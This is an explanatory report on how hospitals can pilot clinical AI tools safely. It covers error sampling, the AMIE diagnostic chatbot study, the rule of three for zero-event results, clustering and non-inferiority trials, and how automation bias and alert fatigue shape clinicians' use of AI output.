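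### How to find errors and harm

The team should define errors before the pilot starts, because reviewers who know that the patient was fine may dismiss a mistake as trivial. In written summaries, most errors are omissions, wrong facts or invented facts (hallucinations). Each error also needs a grade for the harm it could have done if nobody had noticed. In the summariser pilot, a missing penicillin allergy would count as serious even if the doctor happened to ask the patient about allergies. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), senior doctors reviewed summaries of 100 past hospital stays without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written each one. They recorded the errors and scored their potential harm from 0 to 7.

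Incident reports cover only problems that someone notices, so the team also reviews a random sample of all outputs, including unused ones. Suppose the doctors report one serious error among the 600 summaries. Reviewers then check 150 random summaries against the full records and find serious errors in six, or 4%. This suggests about 24 among the 600, although the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 50. Even at the low end of that range, the doctors overlooked or failed to report nearly all of the serious errors.

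In the Stanford pilot, physicians used AI text for 219 of 384 discharges and gave feedback on 100 summaries, 88 of which they had used. Because these 100 were not a random sample, the feedback probably under-represents the drafts physicians rejected. epocrates reports that the most common problem was missing information (25%), followed by factual mistakes (20%), while invented content was rare (2%). Many omissions concerned events after the overnight draft or laboratory data stored outside the notes, and a better language model would not have fixed either problem. Stanford describes the summaries as safe, but the main safety measure was physicians' opinion of how much harm an unedited draft could do, which is weaker evidence than checking what happened to the patients.

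The amount of editing is also a poor guide to the number of errors. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* covered 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York. Doctors who revised the summaries changed 31.5% of the text in AI drafts and 44.8% in drafts by other doctors. Yet the senior doctors who reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in notes that began as AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

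Checking a tool's output statement by statement can reveal faults that users never mention. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an evaluation of a summary tool from Epic in a seven-hospital system. Nearly 98% of the clinicians surveyed found the tool easy to use. But the researchers also used software to split 671 summaries into 40,452 statements and check them, and the software classed almost 12% as hallucinations. That figure is uncertain because they validated the software on only five summaries, where it disagreed with doctors about 3% of the statements. The evaluation also found that the tool had drawn on an average of only 5.8% of a patient's notes.

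The team has to follow patients for long enough to find out whether errors hurt anyone. A missing allergy may cause harm within the hour, but a missing note about a shadow on a scan may not cause harm until a year later. The team records every *serious adverse event*, which means a death, hospitalisation or comparable harm during the study, whatever its cause. It also follows patients who leave the pilot early, since a bad experience with the system may be why they left.

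Most serious events among hospital patients will have nothing to do with the software. People who built or bought the system have a motive to blame the illness, so clinicians from outside the project should judge the cause. They need to see exactly what the doctor saw to decide whether the output was wrong or missing, whether anyone relied on it, and whether the harm would probably have happened anyway. The team should report cases that remain uncertain as possibly related to the software instead of leaving them out.

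### A chatbot that interviews patients before their appointments

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot with many of these precautions. The pilot tested AMIE, a Google chatbot built on a large language model, which interviews patients by text and then suggests possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their clinician. Google's parent company funded the study, and it ran from April to November 2025 at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

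The participants were adults who had booked an urgent visit for a single complaint and who, according to the clinic's triage staff, did not need emergency care. They had to be existing patients whose main language was English and who had a computer on which the supervisor could watch the conversation. The researchers excluded patients who were pregnant or had a mental health complaint. The 100 patients who completed a conversation correspond to about 7% of the 1,452 urgent visits scheduled during the study.

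Those patients were also easier cases than usual in some ways. Of the participants, 51% were under 50, while more than half of all urgent visits were by people over 60. Rare or complex problems made up 8% of the participants' diagnoses, compared with 21% at all urgent visits. The study provides less evidence about older and more complicated patients, whose histories tend to be the hardest to take.

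Each patient talked to AMIE up to five days before the appointment. One of seven supervising doctors watched live and had instructions to stop the conversation in any of four situations:

- The patient seemed at immediate risk of harming themselves or someone else.
- The conversation caused the patient significant distress.
- The supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to stop.

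Straight after the conversation, the supervisor debriefed the patient and corrected any errors. A different clinician received the transcript and a summary before seeing the patient at the appointment.

The first ten patients formed a safety pilot, and only five senior doctors saw them at their appointments. Recruitment then paused while staff reviewed all the data, including the transcripts, to check that the supervision worked. They then resumed recruitment without changing the protocol.

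Of the 114 patients who began a conversation, 100 completed it. Seven did not finish because of technical problems on their side or departures from the protocol, and five because of system failures. The other two turned out to have a pregnancy-related or mental health concern, although the clinic had recorded a different reason for the visit. In ordinary use, some patients the system is not meant for will get through in the same way.

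Supervisors stopped none of the conversations, but they stepped in to speak to three patients. One supervisor asked about symptoms and ruled out an emergency, and another clarified when to seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE after it described a past operation as still to come. The absence of safety stops therefore does not show that AMIE made no errors, and as the next section explains, 100 conversations are too few to rule out rare harm. None of the patients needed an emergency department, so the study could not test whether AMIE would send someone there in time.

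AMIE had become slow after 50 conversations, so the researchers replaced its underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of performance, but their main results combine the two versions. The pilot provides evidence from only about 50 supervised conversations for each version.

### How AMIE compared with the clinicians

Eight weeks after each appointment, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's suggestions read the patient's chart to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 of the 98 patients who attended, and had ranked it first for 55. This is a strong result for a system that could not examine the patients or read their records. But no test had confirmed the diagnosis for 52 patients, so the three doctors often relied on the treating clinician's opinion. That clinician may have read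 AMIE's list beforehand, so some of the agreement could reflect AMIE's influence.

Doctors also rated AMIE's diagnoses and management plans against the clinicians', without knowing which were AMIE's. There was no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but the clinicians' plans were rated significantly more practical and cost-effective. AMIE's plans were only for research, and neither patients nor clinicians saw them, so the absence of safety stops is no evidence that the plans would be safe to follow.

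The lack of a significant difference also does not show that the plans were equally safe. Two of AMIE's 98 plans were rated unfavourably for safety, while none of the clinicians' plans were. Each rating was the median from three doctors, so at least two doctors rated each of those plans unfavourably. The difference could easily be chance, but a hospital that wants to show AMIE's plans to patients should read those two plans before doing so.

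Unlike AMIE, the clinicians could examine the patients and read their records, which makes AMIE's performance more impressive. They could also read AMIE's transcript, so the study did not compare AMIE with clinicians working without AI. The raters could partly tell AMIE's work from the clinicians'. They guessed the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

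Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), writing for Google in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, acknowledge that without a control group the study cannot support quantitative claims about AMIE's efficacy. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, but for 16 of those they had not had a chance to read the material. For the other 44, they rated the material helpful 75% of the time and somewhat harmful once. Outside reviewers should examine that case, because a supervisor who watches only the conversation cannot see harm that arises at the appointment.

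The study by Brodeur and colleagues supports the claim that a clinic can run AMIE, a conversational AI, with selected patients while a doctor watches every conversation. It does not show how AMIE performs unsupervised or with the groups they excluded, or whether patients end up healthier. Their conclusion that conversational AI can be safe for patients with most urgent care complaints is therefore too broad.

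### Expand, repair or abandon

As with a silent trial, the team should decide in advance which results would lead to expansion, repair or abandonment. For the summariser, the rules might look like this:

| Measure | Expand | Repair and retest | Abandon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in the random sample | Under 2% | 2% to 10% | Over 10% | 4% |
| Harm that outside reviewers attribute to the system | None | Minor, with a cause the vendor can fix | Death or lasting injury | None |
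| Admissions for which doctors open the summary | Over 60% | 30% to 60% | Under 30% | 71% |
| Summaries ready on time | Over 98% | 90% to 98% | Under 90% | 99% |

The summariser is popular and reliable and has harmed nobody, but its error rate is too high for expansion. The next step depends on what caused the errors. Suppose four of the six serious errors were missing allergies, because the hospital stores allergies in a database that isn't connected to the summariser. The vendor can connect the database, and the team can then test the new version on past records and draw a new random sample from a few more weeks of live use. If the six errors had unrelated causes, a second round would be much less promising.

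A hospital can decide separately on each task a product performs. In the pilot reported in *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology*, users gave automatic diagnosis coding a median of 9 out of 10 for clinical potential but only 3.5 for time saved, because checking the codes took almost as long as looking them up. A hospital with those results could drop the coding and keep the tasks that did save time.

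Expanding a pilot usually means relaxing its precautions, and it is safer to relax them one at a time. The Boston clinic could first admit patients with several complaints at once while a doctor still watches every conversation. Later it could try lighter supervision, such as Brodeur and colleagues describe for Alan Health's chatbot Mo, where a doctor must rate each reply within 15 minutes. If the clinic made both changes together and a conversation went wrong, staff would find it hard to tell which change was responsible.

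## How much harm a pilot of a given size can rule out

In the Boston pilot, supervisors stopped none of AMIE's 100 conversations. If one conversation in 200 were dangerous enough to stop, a pilot of that size would still have a 61% chance of finishing without a stop. A clean result is more reassuring when the pilot includes more patients.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system seriously harms each patient with probability p, and one patient's outcome has no bearing on another's. Any one patient escapes harm with probability 1 − p, so all n patients escape with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate of harm that is still reasonably compatible with a clean pilot, statisticians usually look for the p that makes this probability 5%:

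(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If no events occur in n patients, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the event rate is about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, credit it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* When keyhole surgery became popular, some surgeons reported series with no deaths or complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advised surgeons to apply the rule to any such series of more than 30 patients.

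| Patients, with no serious harm | Upper limit on the rate | As a fraction | Serious harms this would allow in 20,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 1 in 17 | 1,200 |
| 100 | 3% | 1 in 33 | 600 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1 in 167 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1 in 333 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1 in 3,333 | 6 |

For AMIE, the limit is about 3%. At that rate, if all 1,452 urgent visits at the clinic during the study had begun with an AMIE conversation, supervisors would have had to stop about 43 of those conversations. For either of the two model versions alone, with about 50 conversations each, the limit is 6%.

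Brodeur and colleagues consider 100 patients adequate for measuring safety. They chose the number to suit the clinic's patient volume and to match earlier studies with actors, not to exclude a particular rate of harm. The sample is far too small to detect rare problems reliably, but it is adequate for common ones. A fault that required a stop in one conversation in 20 would have had a more than 99% chance of showing up.

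An upper limit of 3% means that if the true rate were 3%, only about one pilot in 20 of that size would finish without an event. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 3%. Statistical software often gives a limit of about 3.7/n instead of 3/n because it calculates a two-sided interval. If harm occurred in the pilot, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 for one event and 6.3 for two.

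### Whether the limit is too pessimistic

The true rate may be far below the limit, and some statisticians think that quoting only the worst case misleads people. Quigley and colleagues propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate after no events, which for AMIE would be 0.4%. In one of their examples, the risk of a preventable death from sepsis is 1% according to a national audit. One hospital then changes its sepsis care and sees no preventable deaths among 50 patients. Their formula gives 0.8%, and they take this as a sign that the change reduced the risk. But even if the change had done nothing, the hospital would have had a 60% chance of seeing no such deaths. The formula is fine for a rough guess, but it is not a sound basis for deciding that a new system is safer than the old practice.

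A more basic objection is that the rule ignores what people knew before the pilot. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback recommend combining that knowledge with the new data, and warn that using cautious upper limits in later decisions can lead to bad choices. For example, a hospital that compares the upper limit for a new system with the average for its old practice will tend to reject the new system simply because fewer patients have used it.

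Counting earlier evidence is right in principle, but the result then depends heavily on that evidence. Suppose a hospital gives each of 900 harmless conversations with an older chatbot the same weight as each of the 100 in its own pilot. The upper limit on the rate of harm drops from 3% to 0.3%, but only because the hospital assumes that the two chatbots are equally safe. A hospital that uses earlier evidence should show the result with and without it.

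### How easily a pilot misses a rare danger

The same formula gives the chance that a pilot will miss a danger of a known size. This table shows how often a pilot would finish without a single serious harm:

| True rate of serious harm | 100 patients | 500 patients | 3,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | Under 1% | Almost never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% | 74% |

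If a tool seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a 500-patient pilot is more likely than not to include no cases of serious harm. A pilot needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Yet at that rate, a hospital that used the tool on 20,000 patients a year could expect it to seriously harm about 20 of them.

The team should therefore choose the rate it needs to exclude and divide 3 by that rate to get the number of patients it needs. To exclude a rate above 0.2%, for example, it needs 1,500 patients with no serious harm among them. The two wards in the summariser pilot admitted 60 patients a week, so they would need 25 weeks instead of ten.

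Hospitals can also combine their results. Onakpoya, writing on the BMJ's blog site, urges researchers to report even very rare adverse events, because data from several trials may show whether an event needs investigating. Ten hospitals with 300 patients each would reach the 3,000 patients needed. But they would all have to run the same version of the AI in similar ways, define harm identically, and report their results even if they were bad.

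### Patients who share a clinician

The calculation so far treats patients as independent, but they rarely are. If one clinician never checks the system's output, all of that clinician's patients are at greater risk. A pilot with 2,000 patients and 20 clinicians therefore provides less information than one with 2,000 clinicians who each see one patient.

The *intracluster correlation* (ICC) measures how much more alike the outcomes of one clinician's patients are than those of patients in general. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if they are identical. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the standard formula for the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering increases the number of patients a study needs:

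Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the average number of patients per clinician. Dividing the number of patients by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent patients who would provide the same information. As *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains, the effective sample size is close to the full number of patients when outcomes depend little on which clinician a patient sees, and close to the number of clinicians when outcomes depend almost entirely on the clinician.

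In the pilot with 20 clinicians, each clinician sees 100 patients. If the ICC is 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98, and the effective sample size is 2,000 ÷ 2.98, or about 670. If no patient is harmed, the upper limit on the harm rate is about 0.45%, three times the 0.15% that the rule gives for 2,000 independent patients.

For rare events, this correction is only approximate. A pilot without any harm can't be used to estimate the ICC, because the outcome doesn't vary between clinicians. The team has to borrow a value from another study, probably of a more common outcome. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* notes that for yes-or-no outcomes the ICC depends on how common the outcome is, and that estimates are often very imprecise when there are few clusters.

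Assuming a different ICC can change the limit considerably. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested a language model that advises clinicians at 16 clinics in Kenya. They planned for a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies an ICC of roughly 0.006. With that ICC, the limit for the 2,000-patient pilot would be 0.23% instead of 0.45%, and an honest report would give both figures.

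Software may not correct the limit for clustering. *kg nchs* (Ward, 2019) describes a program that calculates limits for clustered survey data. When there are no events, the program cannot calculate the effective sample size, so it uses the actual number of patients and may flag the result for a statistician to review. A hospital that overlooked the flag would report a limit that had not been adjusted for clustering.

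No correction can make up for having few clinicians when the harm depends on how some of them use the system. Suppose the system is harmful only when a clinician copies its output without reading it. If none of the 20 clinicians did this, up to 14% of all clinicians could still do it, no matter how many patients the 20 treated.

### Counting harm and attributing it

The rule of three requires a count of harms the system caused, but a count of serious adverse events also includes harm from the patients' illnesses. *Strengthening the reporting of harms of all interventions in clinical trials* (Abdel Shaheed, Maher and colleagues, 2022) uses the term *adverse reaction* only for events the treatment caused.

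Suppose 2% of patients on the summariser's two wards usually die in hospital. Among 600 admissions, the team would expect about 12 deaths, and chance alone could easily make the number six or 18. If the summariser caused three extra deaths, the total would be about 15, and nobody could tell from the count that anything was wrong.

A pilot without a control group therefore depends on reviewers who judge each case. In the Kenyan trial, reviewers attributed none of the serious adverse events to the AI system. With 4,693 patients in the AI group, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.06% on the rate of serious adverse events caused by the system, or about 0.1% after allowing for a design effect of 1.5. This limit is useful, but it holds only if the reviewers were right about every case. If an AI system suggests a harmless diagnosis and the patient later dies of an undetected cancer, reviewers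 may see the death as the natural course of the disease.

A randomised comparison avoids most of these individual judgements. If patients are randomly assigned to treatment with or without the system's help, illness should cause about as many deaths in each group, and a difference too large to attribute to chance suggests that the system caused it. Evans (2011), in *Adverse effects*, calls randomisation the main tool for separating coincidental events from caused ones in drug trials.

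### How many patients a comparison needs

The drawback is the size of the trial. If p₁ is the rate of harm with usual care and p₂ the rate with the system, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly:

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to the usual standards of 5% two-sided significance and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample size.

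To detect a fall in harm from 2.0% to 1.5%, researchers need about 10,800 patients in each group. To detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, they need about 23,500 in each group, even though the risk has doubled. With a design effect of 1.5, the 23,500 becomes about 35,000 per group, or 70,000 in all.

Few hospitals could run a trial large enough to detect modest differences in hospitalisations or deaths. Agweyu and colleagues considered extending their trial to measure these outcomes, but decided against it after simulations showed that they would need more than 100,000 patients.

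### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equally safe"

A small trial will usually find no significant difference in harm, whether or not there is one. Suppose 1,000 patients are treated with the system and 1,000 without it, and 20 in each group suffer serious harm. The observed difference is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 12 fewer patients harmed per 1,000 to 12 more. The trial therefore cannot rule out that the system raises the rate of serious harm by more than half.

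The Kenyan trial had the same difficulty with serious adverse events. There were 14 with the system and 17 without, and the interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the odds could have fallen by 70% or nearly doubled. Agweyu and colleagues warn against treating the lack of a difference as evidence of "safety equivalence", but their abstract states that the assistance "was safe", which these results are too imprecise to show.

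Researchers who want to show that a system is not appreciably more harmful can run a *non-inferiority* trial. Before it starts, they choose a margin, the largest increase in harm they would accept. The system passes only if the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below the margin.

Suppose the rate of harm with usual care is 2% and the margin is five extra harms per 1,000 patients. The system fails in the trial of 2,000 patients because the interval extends to 12 extra harms per 1,000. If the system is truly no more harmful than usual care, a trial needs about 12,300 patients in each group to give it an 80% chance of passing. If a trial of that size recorded 246 harms in the usual-care group and 258 in the AI group, the interval would run from about 2.6 fewer harms per 1,000 to 4.5 more, and the system would pass because 4.5 is below the margin.

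Choosing the margin requires a judgment about how much extra harm the system's benefits would justify, which statistics cannot settle. Five extra harms per 1,000 might be tolerable if the system also prevented a greater number of deaths, but not if it only saved doctors ten minutes a day. Patients and clinicians should help choose the margin, and the vendor should not choose it alone.

A system can also pass a non-inferiority trial because clinicians rarely follow its advice. The *JAMA Guide to Statistics and Methods* (2014) warns that a treatment may falsely appear non-inferior when patients do not adhere to their assigned treatments. With an AI system, the clinicians' adherence matters. If following the system's advice adds ten harms per 1,000 patients, but clinicians follow it for only 30% of patients, the trial will show about three extra harms per 1,000. The system will then probably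 pass a margin of five per 1,000 if the trial is large enough. The added harm could later exceed that margin if clinicians came to trust the system and followed it more often. Every report of a non-inferiority result should therefore state how often clinicians followed the system's advice.

### Harm that nobody reports

All these calculations assume that the team finds every harm. If staff record only half of the serious harms, the upper limit after a pilot with no recorded harms doubles from 3/n to 6/n, or from 3% to 6% for 100 patients. In the summariser pilot, doctors reported one serious error when the random sample suggested about 24. Actual harm is harder to overlook than an error in a document, but staff may still not report all of it.

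Missed reports also weaken comparisons. If researchers miss half the harms in both groups, a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% looks like a fall from 1.0% to 0.75%, and detecting it takes about 21,800 patients per group instead of 10,800.

In a non-inferiority trial, poor reporting of harm makes an unsafe system more likely to pass. If only half of harms are reported, a true increase of eight per 1,000 would appear as four, below the margin of five. Reporting may also differ between the groups, for instance if staff watch patients in the AI group more closely because the system is new. The safest approach is to have every patient's outcome checked in the same way by people who do not know which group the patient was in.

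### Near misses, simulated cases and stress tests

Someone running a small pilot might reply that waiting for harm is the wrong way to look for rare dangers. Airlines do not judge an aircraft's safety only by counting crashes. A hospital can likewise study errors that staff caught in time and test the system on dangerous cases without involving patients.

This is a good reply because near misses are much more common than harm. Reviewers in the Kenyan trial examined 1,000 pieces of advice that the system gave with its most serious alert and judged 42 to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. An earlier study of records from the same network of clinics, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 records, or 7.8%. Developers can sort those 115 examples by cause and start fixing those causes, which they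 couldn't do with only a report of no serious harm.

The rate of harm, however, depends on the share of unsafe outputs that clinicians catch as well as on how many there are. If 4% of outputs are unsafe and clinicians catch 98% of those, unsafe advice reaches about 0.8 patients in 1,000. If they catch only 90%, it reaches four. Pilots rarely measure this share, and it may well fall after adoption, when staff are busier and supervisors have gone.

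Simulated cases are especially useful for testing emergencies that a pilot excludes or rarely includes. None of AMIE's 100 patients needed emergency care, but a team could write 300 conversations in which the patient describes a heart attack. If a chatbot sent all of these patients to hospital, the rule of three would put its failure rate in such cases below about 1%. If one in 500 real users has a heart attack, the chatbot would miss a heart attack in at most about one in 50,000 users. A pilot would need about 150,000 patients without a missed heart attack to support the same claim.

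That claim depends on the quality of the simulated cases. Three hundred variations on one script are clustered, like patients who share a doctor, so they provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent cases. Real patients also behave differently from simulated ones. The Boston patients rated AMIE's conversations lower than actors had in earlier studies, and Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this may reflect fundamental limitations of simulation.

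In a stress test, the team tries to make the system fail, for example by removing half of a patient's record, entering a weight in pounds where the system expects kilograms, or insisting to a chatbot that a dangerous remedy is safe. Such situations may seldom arise in an ordinary pilot. Brodeur and colleagues think that patients who knew a doctor was watching were less likely to challenge AMIE with claims from the internet. Such challenges can make a language model's answers less safe.

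A stress test can prove that a hazard exists, but passing one provides little evidence about hazards that nobody thought to test for. The kidney model in Toronto failed because the new images were in a different file format, which probably nobody would have anticipated. Most stress tests also examine only the system's output, but whether a dangerous output harms a patient depends on what the clinician does with it. Some tests should therefore have clinicians use the system and include outputs the team knows are wrong.

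## How clinicians behave once they see the output

A hospital cannot tell from a system's accuracy alone how accurate its clinicians will be when they use it, because they may ignore correct output or follow incorrect output. Either habit can cancel the benefit that earlier tests led the hospital to expect.

### Why the system's accuracy is not the team's accuracy

Suppose that, of 1,000 cases, clinicians working alone get 100 wrong and the system gets 50 wrong, including 10 that both get wrong. The system can therefore help in the 90 cases that only the clinicians would get wrong, and do harm in the 40 that only the system gets wrong.

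If the clinicians accept 60% of the useful corrections, they avoid 54 errors. If they also accept 30% of the harmful ones, they make 12 new errors. The total is 100 − 54 + 12 = 58, which is better than the clinicians managed alone but worse than the system's own 50. Other habits give very different totals with the same software:

| How clinicians respond | Useful corrections accepted | Harmful ones accepted | Errors in 1,000 cases |
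|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the system | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| Accept everything | 100% | 100% | 50 |
| Accept some of each | 60% | 30% | 58 |
| Alert fatigue | 10% | 30% | 103 |
| Always know when it is right | 100% | 0% | 10 |

In the fourth row, the hospital has slightly more errors than before, even though the system it bought is right 95% of the time.

The lower total, 50 errors against 58, does not show that the system should decide alone, because both totals count every error equally, regardless of severity. The clinicians in the third row stopped 28 of the 40 harmful errors, and those 28 may have included the most dangerous ones.

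Trials with language models have also found that physicians using a model do not reliably outperform the model alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the study included 50 physicians, and the median score was 76% for those with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial from the same year in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, but still did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

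### What physicians do with wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it. To measure it, researchers need cases where the system is wrong and the clinician would have been right without it.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found acceptance rates close to those in the third row of the table. Their 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, 736 in all. They first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from its sources, and could change their own answer. Physicians switched to the right answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and the model was right, and gave up the right answer 35% of the time when they were right and the model was wrong. Errors fell from 215 to 128, but the published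 counts imply that the model alone would have made 92.

Physicians were much more likely to abandon their own right answer when they thought a cited passage supported the model's wrong one. They did so in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no such support. Developers often add sources, such as the links in the record summariser described earlier, so that users can catch mistakes. In this study, however, a passage on the right topic often seemed to reassure physicians even though it did not prove the answer.

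These figures are imprecise because the model was wrong and the physician right in only 48 cases. The study also had no control group, so some physicians may have corrected themselves simply because they looked at the question twice.

Physicians trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had six written cases to diagnose and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored an average of 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% in the other group, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.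 NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups chose to use the recommendations.

Automation bias may not explain the whole 14-point gap, though, because the comparison group received correct advice on every case and may have done better because of it. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. The flawed advice was also wrong in half the cases, and few hospitals would buy a system with that error rate.

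In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI made suggestions in every consultation, but physicians saw them only in a randomly chosen set. When the main suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time. Those who did not see it still gave that diagnosis 39% of the time, because hard cases mislead both physicians and software. Only the 17-percentage-point difference could be due to the AI, and with so few cases it was not statistically significant.

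Overall, physicians had the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with the AI, compared with 62% without it. The researchers picked difficult cases and barred the physicians from looking anything up, so the gain would probably be smaller in an ordinary clinic. The paper lists the system's maker as an author affiliation.

### What makes people more or less likely to follow a wrong output

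The way a system presents its advice can affect how accurately clinicians diagnose. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to one of four groups, each of which diagnosed 20 cases with scans. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12 percentage points more often than those without AI. The other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy.

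When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw its list of possible diagnoses still gave the wrong diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 30% for those who saw its reasoning. This is surprising, because a list of alternatives ought to encourage doubt. However, GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases) than when it made a list (65% for the first choice). When Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage of showing the reasoning was no longer significant. A hospital should therefore test the format it plans to use rather than assume that longer explanations are safer.

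Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work. If a doctor can accept a suggestion with one click but must type a reason to reject it, this design encourages automation bias.

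Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A system that happens to do well in the first weeks of a pilot can build up trust in the same way.

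The effect of time pressure is less clear. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in about 7% of cases. It was no more frequent when participants had to hurry, but their mistakes may have been more severe. There were too few cases to settle the question.

Clinicians have fewer chances to adopt an AI system's errors when the system is very accurate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the same pathologists worked with and without AI. The system was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings. In 32 readings, or 0.6%, a pathologist did worse with AI than without it, and the researchers attributed 12 of these strictly to the pathologist adopting a wrong prediction. This is reassuring for that system on those slides. If the system were wrong five times as often on the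 hospital's own slides, pathologists would probably adopt at least five times as many wrong predictions.

Most of the language models in these experiments are already old, and the acceptance rates may not apply to newer ones, which make fewer mistakes. People who rarely see a system fail have less reason to keep checking it, so they may be more likely to miss each remaining mistake.

There is less evidence from real clinics, and it is somewhat less worrying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which patients talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The specialists' notes did not differ detectably from those of colleagues whose patients had not used it, which suggests that they were not copying its text wholesale. But comparing notes on average is unlikely to reveal a specialist who followed a wrong suggestion once in 200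 patients.

The common promise that a "human in the loop" will catch the system's errors needs testing like any other safety claim. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers of AI output.

### Alert fatigue and overrides

*Alert fatigue* is the opposite problem, in which staff who receive many false alerts start to dismiss all of them, including the correct ones. Abdelqader and colleagues give the example of a nurse paged at 2 am about possible sepsis in a patient who seems well, after the same algorithm has raised several alerts that shift.

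Workload alone explains much of this. If each alert takes five minutes, the 21 to 35 alerts that Epic's newer sepsis model raised for each true case would take nurses about 1.75 to 3 hours. Older software had the same problem. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

The 103 errors in the table come from assuming that tired clinicians stop accepting useful corrections but keep accepting harmful ones. This can happen with alerts, because staff who dismiss them may still be reassured when none appears, examine the patient less carefully, and miss a case they would otherwise have caught. If fatigue instead made them ignore the system altogether, they would accept fewer harmful outputs too. If they accepted 10% of useful corrections and 5% of harmful ones, there would be 93 errors, and the system would be nearly useless instead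 of harmful.

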